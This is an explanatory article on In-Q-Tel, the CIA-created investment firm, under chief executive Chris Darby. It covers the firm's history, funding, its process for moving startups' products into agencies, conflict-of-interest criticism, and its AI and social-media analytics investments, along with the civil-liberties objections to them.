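# In-Q-Tel's artificial intelligence investments and strategy under Chris Darby

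## What In-Q-Tel is and what Chris Darby took over

In-Q-Tel is a not-for-profit investment firm that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) created in 1999. It uses public money to buy small stakes in young technology companies and to pay them to adapt their products for the intelligence community, the US government agencies that collect and analyse intelligence. Besides the CIA, these include the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works with maps and satellite images. Chris Darby, a former software executive, ran In-Q-Tel from September 2006 to September 2023, and machine learning became central to its work during those years.

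In-Q-Tel takes much of its method from venture capital. Venture capitalists buy stakes in young companies, hoping that a few successes will pay for many failures. The companies an investor holds stakes in are its portfolio companies. Unlike a venture capital firm, In-Q-Tel is a strategic investor, whose main aim is to obtain or shape a technology, with financial return second. Smith (2014), in *In-Q-Tel, Strategic Investor for the CIA*, a set of slides for a National Academies meeting, described it as "not a Venture Capital firm" and traced the model to the in-house investment groups of Intel, Motorola and Disney. A strategic investor can lose money on a company and still count it a success if an agency uses the product, so In-Q-Tel's financial returns are a poor guide to how well it does its job.

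In-Q-Tel mostly looks for dual-use technology, which serves both civilian and military or intelligence users. In an early example, a small Las Vegas company sold casinos a system for catching cheats. The system interested In-Q-Tel because intelligence agencies have a similar need to find hidden links between people.

### Why the CIA wanted an investment firm

The CIA had once led in its own technology, with the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites, but by the mid-1990s it had fallen behind ordinary offices. Ruth David, who came from Sandia National Laboratories in 1995 to run the agency's science and technology directorate, told Government Executive's *Raising The Ante* (2002): "I had to ask for Internet access on my desktop." The fullest account of what followed is *In-Q-Tel* (Yannuzzi, 2000), by a member of the CIA team that set up the firm. According to Yannuzzi, money and talent had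 moved to commercial software, where employees could get rich on shares, and the CIA could not compete for either. The agency also had few ways of finding out what people in Silicon Valley were building, and few of them knew what it needed.

Buying from them was hard too. Most CIA contracts followed the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing, and the Defense Department had found that small companies often refused such contracts because compliance cost too much. Delay was another problem. In an undated AFCEA interview, *Intelligence Agency Seeds Technology Entrepreneurs*, In-Q-Tel's first chief executive, Gilman Louie, said the agency could not spend six to 24 months taking in each piece of information technology when such products had a shelf life of six to 18 months. Louie was arguing for the firm he ran, but a product that took 24 months to arrive would be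 out of date before an analyst opened it.

Accounts differ on who had the idea. Yannuzzi credits David and her deputy, Joanne Isham. In Government Executive's *An unlikely venture capitalist* (1999), Gary Smith, who by then held David's old post, said the non-profit corporation was the idea of George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence. German's *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (2025) calls Sue Gordon, a career CIA officer, the driving force. These accounts are largely compatible, since David made the original proposal, Tenet backed it, and a handful of officers turned it into a company. In 1998 the start-up team spent four months taking the plan to venture capitalists, executives and congressional staff, who criticised it freely. The resulting version differed considerably from David's.

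Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, then established the corporation in February 1999, and the CIA gave it its first contract in March. Tenet and Louie launched it publicly on 29 September under its early name, In-Q-It (1999). It became In-Q-Tel the following January. Gordon insisted on the Q, which refers to the gadget-maker in the James Bond films.

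Louie came from computer games, where he had founded Spectrum HoloByte and designed Falcon, an F-16 flight simulator. His background helped with startup founders, but Stanford's *How The CIA Began Investing In Silicon Valley*, an interview with Louie, describes winning over the intelligence community as just as hard. In 1999, John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists asked how anyone would persuade other investors to back companies that looked like a front for spies. That fear proved largely unfounded. By 2013, In-Q-Tel usually invested alongside leading venture capital firms, some of whose partners sat on its board, according to *Venture capitalism for spy games* (Coster, 2013).

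Yannuzzi expected the main difficulty to lie inside the CIA. If line managers did not accept and use what In-Q-Tel found, the venture would count as a failure, even if the companies did well commercially.

### An independent firm on a CIA contract

In-Q-Tel is legally separate from the CIA. It is a 501(c)(3) corporation, the same tax category as most American charities, and its board of trustees hires the chief executive. It works for the agency under a five-year charter agreement, which sets out general policies, and a funding contract, renewable each year, which describes the work. Neither is subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation; the CIA modelled them on agreements that Congress had allowed the Defense Department to use for research. Under the original terms, In-Q-Tel negotiated its own deals without CIA approval and did only unclassified work. In-Q-Tel or its partner companies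 could keep ownership of inventions, while the government kept a permanent licence to use them.

The In-Q-Tel Interface Center, an office inside the CIA, connects the agency with In-Q-Tel. Its staff ask CIA officers what they need, turn these needs into an unclassified list of problems and pass the list to In-Q-Tel. When a product comes back, the office helps the CIA start using it. It is also responsible for managing the relationship and protecting the agency's security and counterintelligence interests. Christopher Tucker, one of In-Q-Tel's founders, told AFCEA that the arrangement made the CIA, for the first time, set out its information technology problems across the whole organisation in a form that outsiders could read.

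The firm is more independent in law and day-to-day management than in funding. Its founders hoped it would become self-sustaining and rely less on the CIA. ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc*, a collection of the firm's tax filings, shows little sign of that. Contributions, the heading under which public funding appears, made up 98% of revenue in the year to March 2011 and 95% in the year to March 2024. The share fell well below that in some years between, when other income rose sharply, but yearly contributions nearly doubled over the period. The firm also pays its chief executive well, despite its not-for-profit status. Darby received $2.2 million in the year to March 2023, plus $1.1 million in other compensation. German reports that Gordon responds to criticism of this pay by saying that the head of a large defence contractor makes far more.

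### Darby's arrival and the investments he inherited

Darby took over after months of leadership changes. By January 2006, In-Q-Tel had hired Amit Yoran, a former national cyber-security official, as chief executive (Carlson, 2006, *Govt Agencies Aim Capital at Private Sector*). Yoran left after about four months, and an interim chief served until In-Q-Tel announced Darby's appointment on 29 August (In-Q-Tel, 2006). Darby started on 18 September.

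Darby had started his career at the Canadian telephone-equipment maker Northern Telecom and its research arm, then moved to Digital Equipment Corporation. He went on to run smaller firms, including @stake, an internet security consultancy that Symantec later bought, where he assembled a group of well-known security researchers. He then led Sarvega, a venture-backed company whose products secured and routed data passing between business programs. Intel bought Sarvega in August 2005 and put him in charge of its middleware division, which made software that connects other software. When he joined In-Q-Tel a year later, he had already run the kind of company it invests in.

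By then the firm had put roughly $150 million into more than 90 companies. Two of its best-known investments date from this period, though press accounts often don't distinguish them from later ones.

In February 2003, In-Q-Tel invested in Keyhole, which made software for flying over a three-dimensional map of the earth (In-Q-Tel 2003). It was In-Q-Tel's first deal on behalf of the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, now the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Within two weeks the agency was using the software in the Pentagon, and the software later supported US troops in Iraq. Google bought Keyhole in 2004 and released the product as Google Earth in 2005, the year before Darby arrived.

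Palantir sells software that combines records from many sources so that an analyst can search for patterns across, say, phone calls and bank transfers. Neither Coster nor German dates In-Q-Tel's investment in Palantir, but it is usually dated to about 2005, which would also put it before Darby. Most of Palantir's growth came after 2006, and In-Q-Tel under Darby may deserve some credit for the software's spread through the agencies, but hardly for choosing the company. German's headline pairs Palantir with Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Anduril was founded in 2017, so In-Q-Tel's backing of it came under Darby. In-Q-Tel also invested under Darby in Sonitus Medical, which was developing a radio small enough to fit in the mouth, in 2009, and in Bounce Imaging, which makes a camera that soldiers can throw into a room, in 2018.

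### Growth under Darby

In-Q-Tel had backed about 200 companies by May 2013, according to Coster, and 225 by February 2014, according to Smith. Darby put the number at about 500 at a congressional hearing in February 2020 (House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, *Emerging Technologies and National Security*, 2020). The firm counted more than 700 investments by the end of 2023, and in July 2025 German put the number of companies at more than 800.

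On these figures, about six in seven of the investments In-Q-Tel made by the end of 2023 date from Darby's tenure. The firm added some 16 companies a year between 2006 and 2013, then more than 40 a year up to 2020. Public funding rose much more slowly than the number of deals over the second period, so In-Q-Tel presumably wrote smaller cheques, used gains on earlier investments, or both. In-Q-Tel announces most but not all of its investments, so outsiders cannot check the totals against a full list.

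The financial figures below come from ProPublica and, for 2025, from Siviq's *In Q Tel Inc*, which reproduces the latest filing.

| Year to March | Contributions | Total assets |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $56.5 million | $178.0 million |
| 2015 | $93.9 million | $418.7 million |
| 2020 | $103.2 million | $625.2 million |
| 2023 | $124.3 million | $1,028.0 million |
| 2025 | $114.2 million | $980.6 million |

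German reports that in 2025 In-Q-Tel had nearly 200 employees (the filing lists 206), about $1 billion in assets and around $100 million a year from taxpayers. About half the assets are mission-related investments that the firm might struggle to sell quickly. Another $362 million is in publicly traded securities, enough to cover more than two and a half years of expenses at the 2025 rate.

In-Q-Tel had invested in foreign companies since 2002, but it opened its first overseas offices under Darby, in London in late 2018 and in Sydney in 2019. The offices look for startups in their regions and support the firm's work with the British and Australian intelligence communities, which are now among its customers. *Steve Bowsher Assumes Role of IQT Chief Executive Officer*, an In-Q-Tel release from December 2023, reports nearly 100 investments in companies in Britain, the rest of Europe and the Asia-Pacific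 region, about one in seven of the firm's total. It also announced a new office in Singapore, and the firm now has one in Munich too. In-Q-Tel says it has never invested in a Chinese or Russian company.

### The handover and the firm since

Late in his tenure, Darby took on a public role as a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on AI and national security. According to the NSCAI, Senator Mark Warner, then vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, nominated him. The Office of Rep. Jim Himes (2020) dates the nomination to January 2019. Louie, who led In-Q-Tel before Darby's predecessor, also served on the commission.

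Darby's term as In-Q-Tel's chief executive ended on 8 September 2023, and Steve Bowsher, the firm's president, took over the next day, according to the tax filing. In-Q-Tel's *IQT Announces CEO Transition* (2023), dated 2 June, had announced the handover for September, but the December release presented Bowsher as the new chief executive, as though he had only just started. Darby stayed on as a trustee, apparently until September 2024. Cerberus, a New York investment firm, hired him in 2023 as its global head of venture investments, and he still had that title in December 2025 (Cerberus, 2025).

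Bowsher inherited far more customers than In-Q-Tel originally had. The firm had planned to work only for the CIA for its first year or two, while making the results available to the rest of the intelligence community. In-Q-Tel's *our history* now lists more than a dozen US government partners, including the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and several military commands. The Army and the Navy are among the recent additions.

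In October 2026 the Pentagon's research and engineering office also partnered with In-Q-Tel. In-Q-Tel will search for and vet companies in six fields, including applied AI, while the department finds military units willing to adopt the products (*Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters*, 2026). Michael Dodd, the official responsible, set a 12-month target for getting commercial prototypes into field evaluations.

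## How In-Q-Tel moves a startup's product into an agency

The Q Process, as In-Q-Tel and the CIA call it, starts with an agency's need and ends with a product in regular use. *The CIA's In-Q-Tel Model* (Molzahn, 2003) described eight steps. The CIA first defines its needs, In-Q-Tel finds and funds a company, and the CIA must then test and buy the product. Most public information about the CIA's role dates from 2001 to 2003, and the procedure may have changed since. Most of the evidence for Darby's years comes from In-Q-Tel's own executives.

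### From an agency's problem to a shortlist

The In-Q-Tel Interface Center, the CIA office that deals with the firm, drew up its first list of problems in 1999. Its staff interviewed about 100 specialists, collected some 500 suggestions and cut them to 30 to 40 before a final selection. In-Q-Tel's trustees and staff contributed, but the CIA decided what it needed and paid for the office. These details come from Business Executives for National Security's *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001), a report by a panel of 30 executives who reviewed In-Q-Tel after Congress demanded an outside assessment.

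Because the list is unclassified, it can fail to convey what an agency wants. Offices whose problems were entirely secret doubted they were getting value for money. The panel also saw little sign that the list matched the CIA's wider technology plans.

In-Q-Tel decides where to look for companies and pays for the search with its government funding. In its early years it received about 600 business plans a year and funded about 10 companies. Bowsher, who joined as managing partner in 2006, thought the firm couldn't know what it was missing if it only chose the best of the plans it received. According to German, Bowsher trained associates to search newspapers, blogs and newsletters for promising companies and cold-call them. In February 2020, Darby told the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence that In-Q-Tel vetted "literally thousands" of companies a year and met about a thousand.

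In-Q-Tel also writes up companies it does not back. A CIA science director told Bowsher that he valued the firm because it meant "no surprises," since In-Q-Tel had usually briefed him on a new technology months before someone else told him about it. Scouting can be useful to an agency even if it never adopts a product.

The firm's technologists then examine the promising companies. One chief executive told a researcher at the Air Force Institute of Technology in 2004 that "a bunch of PhDs" had sat in his office for two or three months, asking questions no commercial customer had asked. In-Q-Tel also checks each company's finances. Other investors respect the review, and Paul Kwan of the venture firm General Catalyst calls it a "stamp of approval".

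But a technical review can't show that anyone in an agency will want the product. The 2001 panel heard complaints that In-Q-Tel had invested before identifying a user inside the CIA. In one case, a user was eventually found but didn't like the product. When users met the company before the investment, they could help write the description of the work. In-Q-Tel and the Interface Center therefore began looking for a user as early as possible.

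### The deal

In-Q-Tel decides which investments to make. Its original terms did not require CIA approval, but The Wall Street Journal's *CIA’s Venture-Capital Firm, Like Its Sponsor, Operates in Shadows* (2016) reported that In-Q-Tel ran almost all of its investment decisions by the agency.

In a presentation of its terms, In-Q-Tel (2024) described itself as a non-controlling investor that puts money in beside venture capital firms. It can combine four instruments:

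- equity, meaning shares in the company;
- debt, meaning a loan;
- warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now;
- a work program, under which it pays the company to adapt its product to an agency's needs.

It also seeks a board observer, who attends meetings without a vote, or rights to company information.

By March 2001, In-Q-Tel had spent $30.1 million on projects and pilots and only $2.6 million on equity. More recently, it paid the encrypted messaging company Wickr $1.6 million for development work, according to a tax filing that Dugan (2021) discusses. The drone maker CyPhy Works shows the kind of adaptation In-Q-Tel looks for. After investing in 2015, In-Q-Tel suggested changes to the company's surveillance drone, which draws power through a tether and can stay up for hundreds of hours. The US government uses the resulting model, and CyPhy also offered it for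 sale commercially.

George Hoyem, then head of investments, said in a 2020 interview that In-Q-Tel typically invested $1 million to $4 million and made 50 to 60 investments a year. Sherwood News' *Inside the CIA’s Portfolio*, which reports the interview, adds that equity-only deals were around $1 million or less. The 2024 presentation gave lower figures of $250,000 to $500,000 for equity and up to $3 million with a work program. The number of investments may fall, since Bowsher told Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026) that the firm would make a smaller number of big bets.

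Private investors supply most of a startup's money. In 2016, In-Q-Tel estimated that other investors put in $15 for every dollar it invested. By 2025, its estimate had risen to around $40. Neither ratio shows that In-Q-Tel attracted the other money, since some of those investors may have been willing to invest without it.

In a hypothetical deal with figures in the usual range, In-Q-Tel puts $2 million into a startup, $500,000 for shares and $1.5 million for a work program. Private funds add $30 million, or $15 for each In-Q-Tel dollar. If the investors value the company at $100 million after the deal, In-Q-Tel owns 0.5% of it. In-Q-Tel also receives warrants to buy another $500,000 of shares at the current price. If the share price quadruples, it can pay $500,000 for shares worth $2 million, and the $1.5 million gain covers the cost of the work program. If the price falls, it lets the warrants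 lapse. Either way, an agency gets an adapted product to test if the company completes the work.

Introductions may matter more to a startup than In-Q-Tel's money. Sven Kruck, co-chief executive of the German company Quantum Systems, said that In-Q-Tel and other US investors had helped the company gain access in Washington, according to *CIA-backed investor helped top German drones firm break into US*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post in August 2026. The investors helped Quantum win work with the CIA and the FBI. The business was modest, but it gave the company credibility while German demand was still weak.

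Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, who chairs the European Parliament's security and defence committee, warned that the same arrangement could give the United States strategic influence through stakes, observer rights, licences and access to government contracts. A stake as small as the one in the illustration gives little control, so any influence would come mostly from the contracts.

### The pilot and the decision to buy

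An agency decides whether to try the product, and In-Q-Tel's investment does not commit it to buying. After the 2001 review, the Director of Central Intelligence set up a fund to pay for pilots, which normally lasted 12 to 18 months, so that a CIA office could test a product without spending its own budget. If the pilot succeeded, the CIA signed a separate contract to buy the product, directly or after a limited competition.

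Altaeros, an In-Q-Tel company, made an uncrewed, tethered blimp that carried a communications antenna. The blimp ripped apart during a demonstration for In-Q-Tel and an agency that German does not name. The agency suggested buying stronger fabric from a military supplier. Altaeros did so, and the new version worked. An ordinary venture investor could not easily have arranged that advice.

Even a working product could be held up inside the CIA. In 2001, software or hardware for the agency's classified network had to pass up to six review boards and 136 steps, covering matters such as security, counterintelligence and record-keeping. The CIA sometimes lacked the technical staff to install what In-Q-Tel delivered, and in at least one case In-Q-Tel had to do much of the work itself. The CIA had taken In-Q-Tel's first budget from other offices, and some of them resented this as a "tax". Staff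 of both In-Q-Tel and the Interface Center also met resistance to outside ideas. Business Executives for National Security concluded that the CIA was judging In-Q-Tel by a process In-Q-Tel did not control.

The CIA then took steps to simplify its reviews and promote In-Q-Tel internally. According to Molzahn, it had seven pilots running and three more on the way.

### How many products do agencies adopt?

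The best-known figures come from Darby's 2020 testimony. He said that 78% of In-Q-Tel's roughly 500 portfolio companies had successfully piloted their technology, and that 57% of "those companies" had "ultimately been adopted" by the intelligence community. "Those companies" could mean the ones with successful pilots or the whole portfolio. Hoyem's figures from the same year, 70% piloted and about half adopted, are ambiguous in the same way.

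| Rates applied to 500 companies | Piloted | Adopted, if the rate covers piloted companies | Adopted, if it covers all companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darby | 390 | 222 | 285 |
| Hoyem | 350 | 175 | 250 |

Even the lowest figure would be a good result for small companies, most of them new to government. But the pilot rate is hard to interpret. By Darby's figure, the 22% of companies without a successful pilot comes to 110, about as many as In-Q-Tel had added in the previous two years. Either nearly every older investment led to a successful pilot, or new companies reached that point very quickly, or the rate left out companies too new to test.

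The adoption rate also does not measure how much an agency uses a product. One office with a few licences and a whole agency that depends on the software would presumably each count as one adoption. The rate does not show whether the product improved intelligence work or whether the agency still uses it. Forterra, a virtual-reality company that In-Q-Tel backed in 2007, developed tools useful to the military and won government contracts, but it found no commercial market and closed in 2010.

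It is harder still to know what would have happened without In-Q-Tel. Hoyem said that 95% of the companies it backed had never done business with the federal government. In-Q-Tel was plausibly their first route into government, though some would have found another later. The case that In-Q-Tel made a difference is strongest for products with small markets. Bounce Imaging, the maker of the throwable camera, had about $1 million a year in business and was running trials with police forces before In-Q-Tel invested in 2018. It then began working with the Defense Department, and in 2025 its chief executive expected $15 million in business and the department to have close to 1,000 systems by the end of the year. For a software company with plenty of private money and commercial customers, In-Q-Tel may speed up the first government sale by only a few months.

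Independent studies provide only limited evidence. The 2001 panel conducted more than 100 interviews and called In-Q-Tel's progress impressive for a two-year-old venture, though the panel had only three pilots to assess. It found that Congress, the CIA and In-Q-Tel defined success differently, and that two sets of performance measures were already out of date. It recommended a full assessment for July 2004. The review was the fourth in two years, according to Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001).

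The panel was somewhat independent of In-Q-Tel, and several members were sceptical at first. One of them, the venture capitalist Howard Cox, later became an In-Q-Tel trustee; Szoldra's *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups* lists him on the board. The 2004 Air Force study drew on interviews with the heads of a dozen companies In-Q-Tel had funded. Molzahn, writing in a defence acquisition journal, recommended that the Defense Department copy the model. None of the three compared In-Q-Tel's companies with similar ones it had turned down, which would be the best way to show In-Q-Tel's effect.

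### Sinai's objection

Nick Sinai, a former White House deputy chief technology officer, testified alongside Darby in 2020. He was then an adviser at Insight Partners, a large investment firm, where he helped its companies sell to government. Sinai praised In-Q-Tel for funding product development and hiring people who knew startups. But In-Q-Tel had invested in only a few of the companies he worked with, and many venture-backed companies reached the intelligence agencies years after succeeding with civilian departments and the military.

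Sinai blamed several barriers that In-Q-Tel does not remove. A company needs staff with security clearances just to discuss how an agency might use its product, and clearances take a long time to get. The big contractors that build government computer systems also advise agencies on new technology, but they earn their money from custom work that such technology might replace. He proposed a new government unit that would test commercial products, help companies with clearances and contracts, and connect them to users who had money to spend.

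Darby said in his opening statement that In-Q-Tel was "not a government procurement vehicle". He later told the subcommittee's chairman that In-Q-Tel engages with companies before they have a sales vice president. He said a company that already employs someone to run federal sales is "not our target market".

This largely explains why so few of Sinai's companies had In-Q-Tel's backing, since Insight mainly invests in software companies that are already growing fast. It does not resolve the problems he raised with clearances and contracts. A startup that In-Q-Tel finds early will face the same barriers once its pilot succeeds, when In-Q-Tel can offer advice and introductions but cannot buy the product. Sinai stood to gain from easier sales, but the 2001 panel had found much the same weakness in the CIA.

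### Trustees and executives with outside interests

The Wall Street Journal found in 2016 that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's trustees had a financial connection to a company the firm had funded. In-Q-Tel had backed a business linked to a trustee at least 17 times, and in three of those cases the trustee sat on the company's board. In one of the three, Charles Boyd, a retired general on the boards of both In-Q-Tel and Forterra, recommended the investment in Forterra but took no part in the decision. He said he received $5,000 from Forterra as the company closed, and nothing for the recommendation.

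Many of the links were less direct. Peter Barris, a trustee, helped run New Enterprise Associates, a large venture capital firm that already held a stake in the data-storage company Cleversafe when In-Q-Tel invested. Cleversafe sold for $1.3 billion in 2015. Barris did not recommend or vote on In-Q-Tel's investment, and he argued that, if anything, In-Q-Tel had gained from his firm's involvement.

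In-Q-Tel replied that it needed trustees with industry connections, and that some were so involved in technology that it could hardly avoid every apparent conflict of interest. Its rules let trustees recommend companies they have ties to if they disclose the ties to the firm and the CIA and stay out of reviews and votes. The defence is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check how well the rules work. In-Q-Tel had left more than 100 of its roughly 325 investments unannounced.

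Darby chaired the board of Endgame, a cybersecurity company that In-Q-Tel did not fund but whose competitors sometimes applied to In-Q-Tel for funding. He said he stayed out of reviews of those applications, and people familiar with the arrangement told the Journal that the CIA had approved it.

The Journal's findings did not include profits for ordinary staff. The 2001 panel described a compulsory long-term incentive fund that In-Q-Tel paid into on employees' behalf, and judged the overall pay plan reasonable by private-sector standards.

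A later venture gave In-Q-Tel's two most senior executives a more direct interest in the same market. In November 2021, Chain Bridge I, a company set up to raise money from the public and then buy a private business, filed to raise $200 million. The Intercept (2022) reported that Darby chaired it and Bowsher helped lead the group behind it. They were looking for a national security technology company "poised to benefit" from defence spending. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, called it "the revolving door on steroids". In-Q-Tel said its trustees had approved Darby's role in advance as an outside activity, with conditions to keep potential conflicts separate. Both men could still see agencies' needs and startups' plans before other investors could, and the public had to rely on the trustees to enforce those conditions.

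### The October 2026 agreement with the Department of War

In October 2026, the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced an agreement with In-Q-Tel and the CIA on moving tested products to committed users. Once In-Q-Tel has vetted a technology, the department will name "transition sponsors", people or offices responsible for getting validated products into military use. *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* lists five fields besides applied AI: biomanufacturing, logistics under attack, quantum and battlefield information technology, directed-energy weapons and hypersonics.

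A named sponsor should help with the old problem of products that work but that nobody is responsible for. The sponsor may arrive too late, though, because the department promises sponsors for technologies that have already passed vetting. The CIA's early experience suggested finding a user before investing, so that the user could shape the work.

The department aims to hold field evaluations with its combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations, within 12 months. That is a tight target for an investor that, in Szoldra's account, looked for technology agencies could use within 36 months, and it will probably favour products that are nearly finished. A field evaluation is still a pilot, so the department could meet its target by October 2027 without buying any products.

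## The AI and data-analytics companies In-Q-Tel backed

By September 2024, AI companies made up the largest share of In-Q-Tel's publicly listed active investments, according to Sherwood News. Sixteen of them, about 28%, provided infrastructure for hosting or running models, which implies a total of just under 60 AI companies. The best-known ones from Darby's years sell software to help intelligence agencies, which commonly collect far more text, images and records than their analysts can look at.

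### Watching social media and the open web

Darby told the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in 2020 that In-Q-Tel's interest in Twitter began some 12 years earlier, when one of his investment staff took him to a small office in San Francisco. Three men, one of them named Jack (presumably Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey), sat in front of a screen. A message appeared saying that its author had just had asparagus for lunch. Darby asked why he was there. His colleague told him he was "just old" and that the platform would matter to the intelligence agencies in seven or eight years. The colleague said In-Q-Tel should invest not in Twitter but in "all the analytic engines" that could make sense of it.

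Darby told this story to illustrate In-Q-Tel's foresight, but the firm's investments are consistent with it. In 2009 the firm backed Visible Technologies, which identified influential authors in online discussions. In 2010 it backed Recorded Future and NetBase, another social-media analysis firm, according to The Intercept's *In Undisclosed CIA Investments, Social Media Mining Looms Large* (2016).

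Recorded Future collects news, blogs and other web pages. Its early software picked out the people, places and events mentioned in them, along with any dates, including future ones. An analyst could then see on a timeline that several sources expected, for example, a protest in a particular city the following Friday. This method could only predict events that someone had already written about.

Dataminr's software detects events already under way by searching hundreds of millions of tweets a day, along with traffic data and news wires, for unusual patterns such as a sudden cluster of similar messages from one place. It checks each pattern against other data to judge whether the report is credible, then alerts clients. Zarya (2016), in *These Hot Tech Companies Are in the CIA’s Secret Investment Portfolio*, reported that Dataminr alerted clients to the November 2015 Paris attacks within five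 minutes, more than 45 minutes before the Associated Press tweeted the news. Such an alert can't prevent an attack, but it gives an agency more time to respond.

### Processing records, images and text

Databricks sells a cloud service for analyzing datasets too large for one computer, such as those with billions of records. The service is built on Spark, open-source software that the company's founders created. Spark divides a dataset among many machines, which work on their parts at the same time, and then combines the results. A customer puts in raw records and gets back a searchable table, a statistical result or a trained machine-learning model. Sherwood News dates In-Q-Tel's investment in Databricks to 2016 and calls it one of In-Q-Tel's most successful, though In-Q-Tel probably had little to do with Databricks' growth.

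Orbital Insight's software recognised objects or features in satellite images and turned them into figures that an analyst could follow over time, such as the number of ships docked at a Malaysian port. The World Bank used the technology to track poverty. In-Q-Tel later backed Blackshark.ai, an Austrian company whose three-dimensional model of the earth supplied landscapes for Microsoft Flight Simulator. Blackshark.ai also sells a tool for finding chosen types of object in satellite images.

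Primer's software reads large collections of documents, such as court cases, patent filings and newspapers, and summarizes them. This could save CIA analysts a lot of dull reading. But a summary can leave out something important, and an analyst who reads only the summary won't notice.

Celect sold software that shops used to predict demand for their products, and In-Q-Tel hoped that similar methods could anticipate security problems. In one test, researchers fed the software a large database of news stories, and it predicted a steady rise in negative news about security in Ukraine in early spring 2014. Tucker (2017), reporting for Defense One, noted that they ran the test after Russia had invaded. Although the software was not given the outcome, the researchers knew it and could choose a case that was likely to work. A fair test would include many countries, most of them places where nothing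 happened, and count the false alarms.

In 2023 In-Q-Tel backed Behavioral Signals, which analyses recorded speech for signs of emotion and stress. Sherwood News found the company advertising to defence and intelligence customers that it could "predict intent" and detect fraud. These are marketing claims, and stress in a person's voice is poor evidence that they are lying.

In-Q-Tel also invested in the computing power this software needs. Nervana made deep-learning software and was designing a chip to run it. Deep learning trains large networks of simple computing units on examples, and most developers ran it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games. Darby said in 2020 that In-Q-Tel had long looked for companies that could go beyond GPUs and had a "fairly rich portfolio" of them, but he did not name any.

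In-Q-Tel did not announce many of these investments, so some dates below are only the latest by which it had invested.

| Company | In-Q-Tel's investment | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future | 2010 | Mastercard bought it in 2024 |
| Dataminr | By about 2014 | Twitter stopped it serving intelligence agencies in 2016 |
| Databricks | By February 2016 | Worth $43 billion by September 2024 |
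| Orbital Insight | By February 2016 | Privateer, a space-data company, bought it in 2024 |
| Celect | By February 2016 | Nike bought it in 2019 |
| Nervana | By February 2016 | Intel bought it in August 2016 |
| Primer | By November 2017 | Won US military work on detecting disinformation in 2020 |

### From "big data" to AI

In February 2016, In-Q-Tel held its 14th annual CEO Summit in San Jose, where its portfolio companies met officials and investors. The Intercept's *In-Q-Tel CEO Summit* (2016) reproduces the brochure, which divides the firm's work into four areas: advanced analytics, tools for use in the field, infrastructure and security, and mobile technology. AI was not a separate area, though deep learning had a session on the first afternoon, alongside sessions on network defence and data visualisation. Only a few product descriptions mentioned AI or machine learning.

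By November 2017, In-Q-Tel had a technical leader for AI, Charlie Greenbacker. He told Tucker that the intelligence agencies wanted AI for image recognition, language processing and prediction, and gave Orbital Insight, Primer and Celect as examples. Tucker called all three investments new, but the heads of Orbital Insight and Celect had already spoken at the 2016 summit as leaders of portfolio companies. Some of the change was therefore in the label. In 2016 In-Q-Tel had described Orbital Insight's work as "satellite imagery processing and data science at scale", and a year later Greenbacker cited it as an example of AI. Darby noticed founders using the label too. In 2020 he said that almost every pitch he saw had the letters AI in it, which gave him little idea where the money was going.

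Greenbacker also said the US government had spent $1.1 billion on unclassified AI programmes in 2015 and an estimated $1.2 billion in 2016. By comparison, he said, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank had a $100 billion fund, and China's government had put $150 billion into AI in its latest five-year plan.

These figures are out of date, and they were not comparable even at the time. The American figures cover single years and exclude classified work, while SoftBank's fund was meant to last for years and also bought stakes in ride-hailing and office-rental companies. The Chinese figure looks like a mistake. In July 2017 China set a target of 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion, for the size of its core AI industry by 2030, not for government spending.

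Greenbacker was right that AI startups had unusually good access to private money and did not necessarily need In-Q-Tel's. He argued that a little money in the right place could still "bend all this toward the things we care about". That is plausible for a startup that wants government customers, but less so for one with plenty of other buyers.

### The objection to monitoring social media

The Intercept found that the 2016 brochure listed 38 companies whose funding In-Q-Tel had not disclosed. Four of them, including Dataminr and Geofeedia, analysed social media. The CIA had a use for such tools. Its deputy director, David Cohen, had said in 2015 that Islamic State's tweets, taken together, often provided real intelligence.

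But other customers used the same tools on people at home. Geofeedia collected posts tagged with a location and showed them on a map in real time. Its customers included the Mall of America and police in Oakland, Chicago and Detroit. It advertised its research into Greenpeace activists, student demonstrations and campaigners for a higher minimum wage. A Geofeedia executive said the company could predict the potential for violence at Black Lives Matter protests from the location and tone of tweets. The software gave phrases positive or negative points and measured the distance between certain words, so it could easily misclassify an angry tweet as a dangerous one.

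Lee Rowland, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), objected to private companies choosing the algorithms that give people a "threat score". She warned that such algorithms could single people out for their opinions or, unlawfully, for their race or religion. She also objected to government relying on technology companies to build huge files on people from constitutionally protected speech.

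In-Q-Tel deliberately looks for companies with commercial customers, so it should expect a tool it backs for foreign intelligence to be sold at home as well, even though Geofeedia had other investors and might have sold to the police without In-Q-Tel's backing. The ACLU of California later obtained records of police using Geofeedia to follow protests and told the social networks what it had found. Facebook and Instagram cut off Geofeedia's access to their data in September 2016. Twitter did so in October, after the ACLU published its findings.

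### Twitter and Dataminr

Twitter had already stopped Dataminr from serving the intelligence agencies. *Twitter Bars Intelligence Agencies From Using Analytics Service* (Stewart and Maremont, 2016, The Wall Street Journal) reported that the agencies had gained access after In-Q-Tel invested in Dataminr, and had used the service for two years. When a pilot that In-Q-Tel had arranged ended, Twitter told Dataminr that it did not want its relationship with the agencies to continue. Twitter had unusual power over Dataminr because it owned about 5% of the company and allowed no other firm both to receive every public tweet in real time and to sell the results.

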